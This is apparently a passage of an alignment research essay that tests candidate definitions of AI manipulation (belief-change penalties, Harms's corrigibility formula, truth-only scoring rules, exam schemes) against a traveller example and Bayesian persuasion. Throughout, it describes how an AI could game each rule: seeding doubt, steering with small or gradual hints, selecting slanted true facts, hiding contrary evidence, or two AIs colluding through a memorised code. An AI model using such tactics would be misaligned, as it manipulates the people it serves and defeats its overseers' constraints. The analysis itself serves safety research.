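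The commenter compared this to computer security, where it is usually safer to accept only what is on an approved list than to reject only what is on a forbidden one. It may be easier to specify what counts as explaining something than every improper way of influencing someone. This is a reasonable hope, and unlike the ban, the proposal at least gives the AI a reason to say something useful.

David Krueger, whose question to Armstrong prompted the post, raised several objections. The most serious is that the value of information is the wrong measure for one agent to use when informing another. It is computed from the listener's own beliefs before the message arrives, which is why it can't be negative. But a speaker who knows more than the listener can sometimes see that particular information will do harm. Suppose the assistant knows that the road is open and that today's picture from the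 better webcam makes it look closed. By the traveller's own estimate, looking at that webcam is worth 3.32, but the assistant can foresee that she will take the train and lose 8.

The commenter replied that the measure has to be subjective because what people value is subjective. Someone who likes chocolate has more reason to find out whether a cake contains it than someone who doesn't. The commenter also said that you shouldn't get information if you expect it to do net harm. Both points are true, but they don't answer the objection, which is about whose beliefs go into the calculation. On the standard definition, the listener never expects free information to do net harm, even when the speaker does.

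Using the listener's beliefs to value an answer also gives the AI an incentive to create doubt. A truthful answer is worth 4.4 to the traveller when she gives the road a 0.8 probability of being open, but it would be worth about 5.9 if she gave it 0.73, because she would then be undecided between driving and taking the train. An AI scored on the value of each answer when it gave it could score higher by first making her doubt the road and then settling the doubt. If the designers noticed this problem, they could prevent it by calculating the value from what she would have believed under the null policy.

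Krueger considered measuring the change in the listener's expected utility after they take in the information, and said that he didn't like this definition either. He didn't explain why, but there is a good reason to be wary of one version of it, which uses the speaker's beliefs. Write *Q* for the assistant's probabilities and *a*ₘ for what the traveller would do after hearing *m*. The assistant would then score each message by

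$$G(m) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\bigl[u(a_m,h) - u(a_0,h)\bigr].$$

This score can be negative, so it accounts for the misleading webcam picture and for true facts that lead someone to a worse choice. But the message affects the score only through what she does in response. If the assistant knows that the pass is closed, telling her so scores 22, and so does inventing an avalanche. If she tends to ignore reports of closures but is frightened of avalanches, the invention scores higher. A designer could add a separate rule against lying, but the assistant could still steer her by choosing which true statements to make.

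Krueger also objected to defining manipulation by this measure, because that seemed to reduce manipulation to giving people misinformation or information that isn't useful enough. He thought manipulation was different in kind, and wondered whether to require only that the information's value be positive. But if that value is calculated from the listener's beliefs, the requirement would exclude very little. The AI could pick any fact that might change a decision, including one chosen to push the person in a direction that suits the AI.

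His other example, which he credited to Mati Roy, is telling someone a truth that only makes them sadder. The information doesn't help with any decision, so a definition that calls useless information manipulative would count this as manipulation. Krueger thought it didn't really seem like manipulation, though he allowed that one could make a case for it. The example is less of a problem for the commenter's proposal, which was a way of choosing what to share, because an AI that withheld pointless bad news would often be behaving well. But if the traveller asks whether an old neighbour has died, the answer may never change what she does, so an AI that chose facts purely by their value for her decisions would have no reason to tell her.

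## Does it help to limit the size of the change, or to protect only values?

A designer who wanted to limit belief change but still let the assistant speak could penalize changes instead of forbidding them. The assistant would lose more points the further it moved the traveller's beliefs, so it could still make small corrections with little penalty. The idea has some appeal, because brainwashing presumably changes a person's beliefs a lot.

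### What would a limit on size cost?

Such a rule needs a way to measure the distance between an old belief and a new one. A standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *p* stands for a person's old probabilities and *p′* for their new ones, it is

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_h p'(h)\,\ln \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)},$$

where *h* runs over the possible states of the world and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows without limit as the person becomes sure of something they had thought very unlikely. The table applies it to the traveller, who plans to drive but will take the train if her probability that the road is open falls below 0.733. Like her, the figures are illustrations.

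| Her belief that the road is open | Size of the change | What she then does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 (she hears "open") | 0.22 | Drives, as planned |
| 0.8 to 0 (she hears "closed") | 1.61 | Takes the train |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.22 | Takes the train |
| 0.8 to 0.73 | 0.014 | Takes the train |

The penalty for telling her that the road is closed is seven times the penalty for telling her that it is open, although only the warning would improve her trip. If she had been 99% sure that the road was open, the penalty for the warning would have been 4.6. So the penalty is largest when someone is confidently wrong, which is when they most need to hear from the assistant.

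Other numbers would give the same pattern. The penalties for the two truthful answers are the 0.32 and 2.32 bits of information those answers give her, converted to natural logarithms. The divergence averaged over the answers she expects always equals the information the answers carry, so penalizing divergence in effect penalizes giving her information.

A limit on size also doesn't stop the assistant from steering her. A hint that lowers her probability that the road is open from 0.8 to 0.73 counts as a change of about 0.014, and it makes her take the train. If the road is in fact open, she loses 8 by taking the train. A limit just high enough to let the assistant truthfully say "open" would also let it talk her down to 0.5.

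A penalty can make steering more attractive than informing. Suppose the assistant knows that the pass is closed, and its score is how well her trip goes minus the penalty. Saying "closed" gets her onto the train with a penalty of 1.61. A vague remark about the weather that lowers her probability that the road is open to 0.73 also gets her onto the train, with a penalty about a hundredth as large. The assistant therefore has a reason to get her onto the train with a hint and leave her thinking that the road is probably open.

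It could also move her gradually. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so halving a step cuts its divergence to about a quarter. Moving her from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step produces a divergence of 0.22. Ten equal steps produce a total of about 0.02, if the rule measures each step from where the last one ended.

### Comparing the person with how they would have been anyway

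The gradual route stops working if the rule measures the total change from what the person would have thought under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. Harms's 2024 formula for manipulation makes this kind of comparison, although it protects values instead of beliefs. He was trying to define corrigibility mathematically and wanted a score that a corrigible AI would keep low:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0,\, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\bigl(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\bigr)} - 1.$$

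Here *π* is the AI's policy, *π*₀ is the null policy and *V* is the person's values. *P*(*V* | *π*) gives the probability of each set of values the person might have if the AI follows *π*. The function sim compares these probabilities with those under the null policy. It equals 1 if the two match exactly and would equal 0 if they didn't overlap at all. Harms assumes that every set of values always has at least a tiny probability, so the formula never divides by zero.

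Empowerment is how much the policy raises the person's power compared with the null policy, where power is roughly how far their values shape the world through their actions. Harms illustrates power with a queen who likes pizza best. She has some power over her diet if her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and more if they always do. But if they read her face and bring pizza whatever she says, she has none, even though she eats pizza every night. Because of the max in the formula, making someone less powerful raises the manipulation score, but making them more powerful doesn't lower it.

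Harms needed to compare values because an AI that cared only about a person's power would completely reshape their values if that made the person more powerful. He suggests *e* raised to the power −*D* as one option for sim, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the policy doesn't disempower the person, the score is then *e* to the power *D*, minus 1, which is a size penalty applied to values. Suppose someone would have a 0.2 chance of coming to care about farm animals if the AI did nothing. A policy that raised the chance to 0.27 would score about 0.014, and one that raised it to 1 would score 4.

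Harms said this was a bad way to measure changes in values because it discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy. He knew of no better formula and thought this one would do for toy problems.

He has since told readers to discard the wider formalism because of a mistake in how it measures power. The measure subtracts a baseline, so an AI could raise its score by making the world terrible in the baseline case. That turned out to be the case where people's actions match their values, as they usually do in real life. The comparison of values doesn't depend on that mistake, but it has other problems.

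One loophole is that the formula compares probabilities and doesn't follow an individual. In the farm animal example, the AI could spin a wheel that comes up "caring" one time in five, then brainwash the person into whichever values came up. The probabilities would be the same as under the null policy, so this part of the formula would measure no change. The loophole narrows if the AI is already nearly certain what the person would have valued, but then the formula heavily penalizes any change of mind the AI prompts.

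### Other people's influence

A commenter on Harms's proposal pointed out that the AI couldn't defend people from anyone else trying to manipulate their values, perhaps even if they asked it to. Under the null policy the manipulator would have succeeded, so the AI scores best by letting that happen. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let someone use a general tool it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, the AI might do the manipulating itself on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done it.

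The null policy also has strange consequences over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owners would probably switch it off and build another one. If the replacement would have changed their values, the real AI has an incentive to change them in the same way. And an AI whose advice has already changed someone's values can raise its score by undoing the change. Harms warned that such an AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had learned through it. For example, if someone took up philosophy after talking to the AI and came to care more about honesty, the AI would have a reason to reverse that change.

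To fix this, Harms suggests making the comparison over a very short time. Suppose that each minute the AI has a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing and doing nothing. The rule would compare the person's values with what they would be if the AI froze for this minute only. The AI could then build someone a fortress on request, since freezing for a minute would hardly change their values. But a short comparison would again let an AI change a person's values gradually. The change would look almost harmless in every minute, and by the end of the year the person might want something quite different.

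Another baseline is what the person would conclude alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Pushing them towards those conclusions would then count as advice, and pushing them away would count as manipulation. Steven Byrnes considers this option in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and thinks it deserves some attention, but he has several doubts. The person might go mad given infinite time, and it isn't clear that the reflection would have a single result, or one that we would like. He also asks how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether an AI that deferred to an imaginary future version of you would still accept correction from you now. This baseline would at least let the AI talk about philosophy. But to use it, the AI would need to know where ideal reflection leads, which is much harder to work out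 than whether it has just changed somebody's mind.

### Could each request carry its own allowance?

Another commenter proposed that how much the AI may influence a person should depend on what the person has asked for. Someone who says "teach me about philosophy" expects some of their opinions to change. The AI would compare simple ways of carrying out the request and avoid any with an unusually large effect on the person's values. It also wouldn't go out of its way to keep those values fixed, because that would be unusual too. If it was unsure how much influence the person wanted, it would ask. The commenter wanted the rule to allow actions that plainly protect the person's safety and channels of communication.

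This is better than a single limit for everything, since a philosophy lesson and a weather report would get different allowances. Harms thought it might work but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes the people it serves into holding certain values. An AI teaching philosophy could use its allowance of influence to promote those values in exchange for the resources. Its student would change no more than a philosophy student ordinarily does, but would move toward the values the propagandist wanted.

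So the AI would have to use the allowance in what Harms called a "central" way, meaning roughly the way people typically carry out such a request. Whether an influence is allowed then depends mostly on what counts as "central", because the amount of influence doesn't distinguish a lesson from a bribe. It also depends on whose lessons set the standard. If people came to learn most of their philosophy from AI systems, those systems would gradually determine what counted as ordinary influence.

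For actual training, Harms doesn't recommend any such formula. He would train the AI to imitate carefully chosen examples of good behaviour, starting with uncontroversial cases in a narrow range of tasks, and to be passive outside that range. He trusts people to notice subtle problems in concrete cases more than he trusts an equation. A commenter worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that which one the AI learned would depend on luck. There is little evidence either way. In an interview published by Wilbin, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility and called for experiments.

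### Do plain facts change what people want?

Harms's formula protects only values, which suggests a simpler rule. The AI could change any of a person's beliefs, and therefore any of their plans, as long as it left their values alone.

Byrnes at first objected that this would still forbid far too much, since even a plain fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he had meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. His rule would let an AI tell him that a shop was closed, which would only change his plan to go there. The AI shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering, unless it had to in order to cancel out some other pressure on him. He agreed that facts could be dangerous, and said he worried, among other things, about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of them.

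Byrnes said he had considered only two rules. One would protect what a person is trying to do right now, and would forbid the AI to mention that the shop was closed. The other would protect what the person would want after ideal reflection. Harms placed his rule between the two by separating a person's world model from their values. In his example, he was driving home through a small town when an accident closed the road, so he took a detour through the country. He still wanted to get home, and he judged the outcomes as before.

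The traveller needs her assistant to tell her that the pass is closed, a fact that changes her route but not her values. A rule that protects only values lets the assistant tell her this without penalty, whereas the strict ban and the size limit both penalise it.

Unfortunately, it also lets the assistant lie to her. If the assistant says "closed" when the road is open, she takes the train and loses 8, even though her values haven't changed. Harms's full formula might discourage some of these lies through its other term, since a person acting on false beliefs has less power to get what they want. When a commenter asked why the AI wouldn't make the queen order pizza every time, Harms answered that her orders would then no longer depend on her values, so her power would be zero. But a designer who kept only the protection for values would need a separate rule about beliefs.

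### Can anyone separate the two in a real person?

The rule also requires a clear separation between beliefs and values, which the traveller has only because the example assumes it. Suppose the assistant tells her true and vivid stories about drivers who spent the night in a snowdrift. She still gives the road a 0.8 probability of being open, but she rates a failed drive at −35 instead of −20. Driving is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 35 = 1, so she takes the train.

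One could say that the stories changed her values, because she now minds being stranded more than she did, or that she always minded cold and fear this much and has only now learned how cold and frightening a snowdrift is. The stories are a violation under the first description and useful information under the second. Her choice of the train fits both, and it would also fit a third description, that she had become less sure of the road.

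Harms's pig example raises the same difficulty. Someone who learns how pigs live may start to care about them for the first time, or may have always cared about suffering without knowing how much pigs suffered. Commenters on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* doubted that such questions have definite answers, because people may be too muddled. One said that we mix beliefs, intentions and preferences together, and confuse what we want for its own sake with what we want as a means. Another described people as bundles of contradictory desires. If that is right, learning a fact may change which desire is strongest without adding or removing any.

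The distinction is still useful. News that a shop or road is closed almost always changes only people's plans, and an assistant that could recognize such cases would already be fairly helpful. The hard cases are facts about suffering, death, religion or one's own family, which are also subjects where people have the most reason to fear manipulation. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his original objection. He still couldn't use Harms's rule, because he works on AI with motivations loosely modelled on the human brain's, and he has no good idea how to give such a system such an abstract goal.

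People sometimes want their values changed, too. One commenter argued that when people consent to influence, it is guidance, therapy or coaching, and that there are plenty of clear cases. Another replied that a fair number of people consent to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. On this view, consent is a prediction that your future self will be glad of the change, and the prediction can be wrong.

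Harms gives the example of a man who, on Monday, wants to want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions and leave his neurons alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified. A commenter thought the AI should ask him when and how he wanted to be influenced. Both answers leave the decision to the man, which seems right, but the AI still has to describe the options to him, and its description may affect which one he picks.

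### Can a limit be neutral about what matters?

All these rules are meant to restrain the AI without first settling what is good for people. Armstrong doubts that this can work in general. He compares the problem of manipulation with research on low-impact AI, meaning systems that do something useful while changing the rest of the world very little. He thinks low impact can't be defined in full generality without referring to human values, though he says he bases this more on experience than on a complete formal argument.

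Armstrong's argument starts with an AI that does something useful and has, by our standards, a low impact. We can always invent a utility function (a way of scoring outcomes) that depends only on the useful thing the AI did and scores it as the worst thing the AI could have done. Measured by that function, the AI had an enormous impact. To call the impact low, we have to ignore such functions, and he thinks we use our own values to decide which ones to ignore.

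A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, no AI could be friendly, since for any action, some utility function rates it very badly. Yet an AI can be friendly to us, the commenter said, without being friendly to every conceivable set of preferences. Armstrong agreed but said that this fitted his view, because nobody can define friendliness to us without using our values either.

The commenter then suggested that designers could judge an AI's impact by a wide range of simple goals, such as staying switched on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible. Many goals require the same resources and options, so an AI that kept its ability to achieve these goals roughly unchanged would probably not change our ability to achieve ours. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, deciding which goals are reasonable had always required some human values. Another participant noted that an AI that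 only watched would have almost no impact on the world, but many people wouldn't want it recording their sex lives. The commenter agreed that an AI allowed only a small impact could still violate people's values.

The reply defeats the broadest version of Armstrong's argument, because the existence of a perverse utility function doesn't show that every practical limit must fail. But influence on beliefs is hard to capture with a neutral limit. The move from 0.8 to 0.73 matters to the traveller because it crosses the point at which she changes her plans, and that point depends on how much she wants to see her friend and how much she dreads the snow. Another traveller with the same beliefs might not change her plans until her probability fell to 0.3. Averaging over many possible travellers gives a general measure of how far a belief has moved, and by that measure the hint that leads this traveller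 to take the train still looks tiny.

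## Can the rule allow only changes toward the truth?

The rules so far apply in much the same way to true and false answers. An obvious fix is a truth-only rule, which lets the AI change a person's belief only if the change brings them closer to the truth. This seems to address much of what people dislike about manipulation, since its victims often end up believing something false.

### How close is a belief to the truth?

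The rule needs a way to score a belief against the facts. Forecasters have used one since 1950, the Brier score:

$$S(p, y) = (p - y)^2.$$

Here *p* is the probability someone gives to a claim, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table applies the score to the traveller, assuming she trusts what the assistant says.

| The road is | The assistant offers | Her belief that it is open | Her Brier score | Does the rule allow it? |
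|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "open" | 0.8 to 1 | 0.04 to 0 | Yes |
| Open | "closed" | 0.8 to 0 | 0.04 to 1 | No |
| Open | A gloomy hint about the weather | 0.8 to 0.73 | 0.04 to 0.07 | No |
| Closed | "closed" | 0.8 to 0 | 0.64 to 0 | Yes |
| Closed | "open" | 0.8 to 1 | 0.64 to 1 | No |

So the truth-only rule permits both truthful answers and forbids both lies, which none of the earlier rules did. The answer that the size limit penalised most does best under this rule, because correcting a confident mistake improves the score more than anything else. If the rule compares her belief with what she thought before, it also forbids misleading silence. An assistant that has always warned her of closures may not stay silent about today's, because its silence would move her belief from 0.8 to 1 when the truth is 0.

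Why square the difference? As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. A scoring rule is proper if people can't expect to do better by stating a probability other than their real one. If someone's real probability is *q* and they state *p*, their expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

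which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The plain distance between *p* and *y* doesn't have this property. Someone who is 80% sure expects a distance of 0.32 if they say 0.8 but only 0.2 if they say 1. An AI that used plain distance would therefore have a reason to turn people who were rightly 80% sure into people who were certain.

For a single yes-or-no question, the designer's choice of proper rule hardly matters, because the same direction counts as toward the truth under all of them. But an answer usually changes several beliefs at once. Suppose the traveller gives each of three true claims a probability of 0.4, and a message then raises two of them to 1 and lowers the third to 0.01. Her total Brier score improves from 1.08 to 0.98. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth, and her total under it worsens from 2.75 to 4.61.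 Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently in this way however much data there is, so the choice has to suit the purpose.

Under the Brier score, then, an AI could offset one falsehood with two truths. A designer could prevent this by requiring that no belief become less accurate, but that would also forbid stating some plain facts. Suppose the friend who said she would be away if the pass was open has since changed her plans without telling the traveller. Truthfully telling the traveller that the pass is open strengthens her false belief that her friend is away. To allow the answer, the rule has to give more weight to her belief about the pass than to her belief about her friend, and how much more depends on what she cares about.

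### Can better beliefs lead to a worse choice?

A person can also move toward the truth and make a worse choice as a result. Krueger gave an example in the comments under Armstrong's post on manipulation. Someone has to choose between two options with uncertain returns, such as slot machines. She estimates that the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, but they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she plays the second.

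An AI now shows her a long run of genuine results from the second machine only. She learns, correctly, that it pays about 2/3. She has learned nothing about the first machine and still expects it to pay 1, so she switches to it and earns 1/6 less per play on average (1/2 instead of 2/3). Krueger thought that if the AI did this on purpose, it should count as a form of manipulation.

In Krueger's example, her uncertainty about each machine has a variance of 1. If single results also have a variance of 1, and the ones she sees average 2/3, only four are enough to make her switch. The squared error in her estimate of the second machine eventually falls from 1.78 to about zero, while her error about the first stays at 0.25. By that measure, the AI has made her beliefs much more accurate.

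None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because by her own estimate the results were worth seeing.

A defender of the truth-only rule can reasonably reply that the AI did give her a false belief. Her probability that the second machine paid more fell from 0.76 to 0.37, which worsened her Brier score on that question from 0.06 to 0.40. A rule that scored this comparison would have forbidden the AI to show her only those results. However, the designer or the AI would have to know that this was the comparison to score. That is easy enough with two slot machines, but much harder if someone asks about one job offer without mentioning the others she is weighing, or hasn't yet decided what she wants from a job.

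The AI could also have shown her results from both machines. Someone who knows the whole truth about her options can't go wrong in this way, but nearly every real answer gives only part of the truth.

### Accurate beliefs that suit the speaker

In Krueger's example, the person is left worse off and nobody necessarily benefits. But a speaker with an agenda can improve a listener's beliefs in exactly the way that leads the listener to the decision the speaker wants.

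*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think the probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why, and she updates her beliefs correctly. She convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

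With no investigation, she always acquits. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with a flawed investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt with probability *x* if the defendant is innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge's probability of guilt becomes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}.$$

The prosecutor wants *x* to be as high as possible without this fraction falling below 0.5. It equals 0.5 when 0.7*x* = 0.3, so he picks *x* = 3/7. The investigation then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge convicts whenever it does. In the other 40% of cases she is certain the defendant is innocent, because this investigation never clears a guilty person.

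Her beliefs do become more accurate on average. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Afterwards, she assigns a probability of 0.5 in 60% of cases, for an expected score of 0.25. In the rest she is certain and right, which scores 0. Her overall expected score falls to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

| Investigation | Convictions | Judge's expected Brier score | Correct verdicts |
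|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.21 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 0.15 | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0 | 100% |

The judge gets 70% of verdicts right with or without the investigation, but the investigation changes her mistakes from letting only guilty people go free to sending only innocent people to prison. Its value of information is therefore zero for her, and the whole benefit goes to the prosecutor.

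The trick works because evidence that raises her probability of guilt in some cases has to lower it in others. Lowering it doesn't hurt him, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

A similar trick would work on the traveller. Suppose a railway company pays for her assistant and lets it choose which webcam to show her. It picks one that always makes a closed road look closed, but also makes an open road look closed 69% of the time. When the road looks closed, her probability that it is open falls to 0.733. Driving and the train are equally good at that probability, and we can suppose that she takes the train. She then takes the train on three trips in four, although the pass is closed for only one in five. Her expected Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.147, but her trips are still worth 4 to her on average, the same as before she had an assistant.

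The prosecutor has to commit to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a proposed honesty benchmark, points out that AI advisers usually see the facts first and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. It therefore models their advice as cheap talk, in which speakers can say what they like without penalty. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the ability to commit never leaves the speaker worse off, so no prosecutor could get this judge to convict more than 60% of the time under other rules of communication.

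That ceiling holds for a judge who updates perfectly, but real people are easier to sway. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) extends the model to include framing, meaning a message that may shift beliefs in ways probability theory wouldn't justify. Suppose a slanted opening speech moves the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, although only 30% of defendants are still guilty. The prosecutor can now use an investigation that points to guilt for two-thirds of the innocent, and the judge will still convict whenever it does. He gets convictions in 77% of cases, and only 53% of her verdicts are correct. Yet her average Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.19. The speech and the investigation together therefore pass the truth-only rule, even though the speech alone would break it.

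### Should the rule judge each message or the average?

The prosecutor satisfies the rule because the calculation averages over everything his investigation might report. If the rule applied to each message separately, it would forbid some of his reports. When an innocent defendant's test points to guilt, reporting the result raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, away from the truth, so the prosecutor could not report it.

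Honest evidence sometimes also moves beliefs away from the truth. The better of the traveller's two original webcams is right nine times out of ten, so one day in ten it makes an open road look closed. If she looks at it on such a day, her probability that the road is open falls from 0.8 to 0.31, and her Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.48. If the rule applies to each message separately, the assistant broke it by showing her an honest picture. An assistant that didn't know whether the road was open couldn't tell whether it was allowed to show her the picture.

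The webcam is good on average because it improves her expected score from 0.16 to 0.075. The same holds for any honest source. Waghmare and Ziegel show that under every proper rule, the score a person expects from stating their real probability is a concave function of that probability. For the Brier score, this function is *p*(1 − *p*), the same measure of uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin use. People who update correctly can therefore never expect evidence to make their score worse. But this result also applies to the prosecutor's investigation and the railway's webcam, so a rule based on averages would also permit them.

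A stricter rule would require the AI to leave people as close to the truth as it can, whereas the truth-only rule accepts any improvement. This would resolve the prosecutor and railway examples, because the prosecutor would have to run the perfect investigation and the railway's assistant would have to choose a better webcam. I think it is the best version of the idea. However, it gives the AI a reason to say false things to people who don't take full account of what it tells them. Suppose the assistant gives the road a 0.3 probability of being open, and the traveller, who starts at 0.8, always moves only halfway toward whatever it tells her. If it says 0.3, she ends up at 0.55. If it claims to be certain that the road is closed, she ends up at 0.4, which is closer to the assistant's own estimate. Armstrong's earlier post *True understanding comes from passing exams* asks whether an AI should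 allow for people's biases in this way, by giving them inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. A designer could forbid false statements separately, but would then be back to regulating what the AI says as well as what people end up believing.

### Armstrong's argument about explaining and manipulating

In the post that Krueger was commenting on, Armstrong argues that this approach comes close to rewarding what it was meant to prevent. Honest explainers and clever manipulators both simplify, select and emphasise, and both can stick to true statements, so you can't tell which one an AI is from its behaviour or its truthfulness. His point that the order of true facts can manipulate people has some support in psychology. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how AI systems slant factual writing, cites earlier studies in which the order of arguments affected how important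 they seemed.

Armstrong says the only remaining difference between informing and manipulating you is whether you understand the situation better at the end. That is hard to measure, and even with a perfect measure, he would still object that an AI rewarded for your understanding is aiming at your mental states, as a manipulator does. He also finds this conclusion odd, because people usually think of manipulation more in terms of the means used than the result.

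I find the first half of the argument convincing and the last step less so. Aiming at somebody's mental state can't be enough to make an act manipulative, as the commenter's point about teachers suggests. But the last step does show that rewarding the result leaves the AI free to use any means that produces it, so the AI would frighten people if that got them to the right answer faster than reasoning with them.

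The same commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. He meant that we use some of our own values to tell education from indoctrination, not that nobody can tell them apart. The commenter found this worryingly postmodern and asked why there shouldn't be a neutral way of sharing truth if truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

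Others in the discussion answered that nobody has time to learn every truth, so a set of goals or values has to determine which ones people learn. Armstrong answered that people's beliefs and values are intertwined. He thinks greater understanding tends in practice to come with a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. He likes those changes, but he can see why others don't. His point seems right to me about an education, but fairly unimportant for a question about a mountain road.

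Krueger replied more generally that Armstrong had shown that naive definitions of manipulation fail, which is far from showing that no definition could succeed. Krueger thought it plausible that a good definition exists, but also that none exists, that any good definition is too complex for anyone to grasp, or that the word covers several conflicting ideas. Armstrong thought one could define explanation, but he wasn't confident that one could define explanation free of manipulation.

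### Could an exam measure understanding?

*True understanding comes from passing exams* addresses the half he was hopeful about. It assumes that getting true statements out of an AI is the easy part. But a true statement can mislead. For example, "This strategy will reduce the incidence of cancer" might be true because the strategy kills everybody. We want the person to understand, and one sign of understanding is being able to answer new questions.

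One AI studies fresh evidence and teaches a person about it. The person then answers one yes-or-no question, drawn at random from a list too long for anyone to memorise the answers. The AI earns a reward if the person answers correctly. Many of the questions would be incomprehensible to a layperson, so a second AI puts the chosen one into plain language. The second AI hasn't seen the fresh evidence and never hears from the person, so it can't pass on the answer. Without that evidence, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely to be right for every question, and each question appears on the list along with its opposite, so always saying "no" doesn't help. The tests would be occasional and unannounced, which would keep the first AI honest without testing people after every conversation.

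This is ingenious, and it would at least penalise an AI that left people with only a slogan, but commenters found problems. One pointed out that if most of the questions concerned things that don't matter to anyone, a person could pass without noticing the part that does. Another suggested that the two AIs could cheat. The first could have the person memorise a code as a row of imaginary objects, and the second could translate a question about blood proteins into "is the third object a warm colour?" The person would answer correctly without understanding anything. The reply was that this scheme would be brittle, because both AIs would need to know the exact code. Nobody knew whether memorised codes would work better than real understanding once there were billions of questions.

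The exam also has the weakness shown by the two slot machines. The person might do better on most of the questions but worse on the one her decision depends on.

### Can a sceptical listener protect herself?

Perhaps the rule doesn't need to catch every slanted selection of facts, if listeners can allow for the slant. The slot machine player might wonder why the AI was showing her only one machine. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study a decision-maker who depends on people who have a stake in her decision and can give her only verifiable information. If she is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables are relevant and what the interested parties want, she may be able to get all the relevant information from just one of them. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between several parties isn't generally enough,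 though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

Restaurants that can choose whether to post their hygiene grades illustrate the reasoning behind the optimistic case. The cleanest restaurant posts its grade. The next cleanest then posts its own so that customers don't group it with the dirtier ones, and so on down the list. In the end, only the dirtiest restaurant has nothing to gain from posting, so customers can safely assume that any restaurant without a posted grade has the worst one.

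Real listeners are less suspicious than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran the game in a laboratory. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or keep quiet, but couldn't lie. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should reveal it. Senders revealed nearly all the highest numbers but often hid lower ones, including some in the middle. When guessers heard nothing, they guessed too high. Senders had, on average, predicted this correctly, and they earned more by hiding those numbers.

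Guessers improved when they learned the true number straight after every round, and improved much more slowly when the feedback was slower or vaguer. Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each guesser was, and found that most allowed for the silence either almost fully or hardly at all. If users of AI systems divide in the same way, scepticism will protect many of them but not the rest.

The guessers also had an easier job than most users of an AI. They knew that there was a hidden number, what range it came from and what the sender wanted. A user who gets five accurate paragraphs about a medical treatment may not know that a sixth is missing. A user who assumes the worst of every omission may catch a deceptive AI, but she will often be wrong about an honest one that left something out to save her time.

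### Who decides what is true?

All the calculations above use *y*, the fact of the matter. The assistant doesn't have *y*, only its own opinion. If it gives the road a probability *q* of being open, the formula for the expected Brier score shows that it expects to improve the traveller's score whenever

$$(p' - q)^2 < (p - q)^2,$$

where *p* is her old belief and *p′* her new one. In practice, then, an AI that follows the truth-only rule moves people toward whatever the AI thinks. That is fine if the AI is usually right. If it is wrong, it will mislead people in good faith and count each success as an improvement.

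A mistaken AI would also have a reason to hide the evidence against it. Suppose the assistant is nearly certain that the pass is closed, but the webcam shows cars driving over it. The assistant would expect the picture to move the traveller away from the truth, so the rule would forbid showing it to her. She would lose her best chance of finding out that the assistant was wrong, and so would anyone who relied on her to notice.

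The designers could supply the truth themselves in the case of the road, since someone can drive up and look at the barrier, and training could score the assistant against what they find. Most training doesn't work like this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that the basic training of a language model teaches it to predict how a text continues. Such a model may say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then call this a superstition when it is given a text that asks whether it's true. Companies train models further to make them more accurate, but someone has to decide which answers are accurate. If human raters decide, the AI learns to move people toward what the raters believe, including their mistakes.

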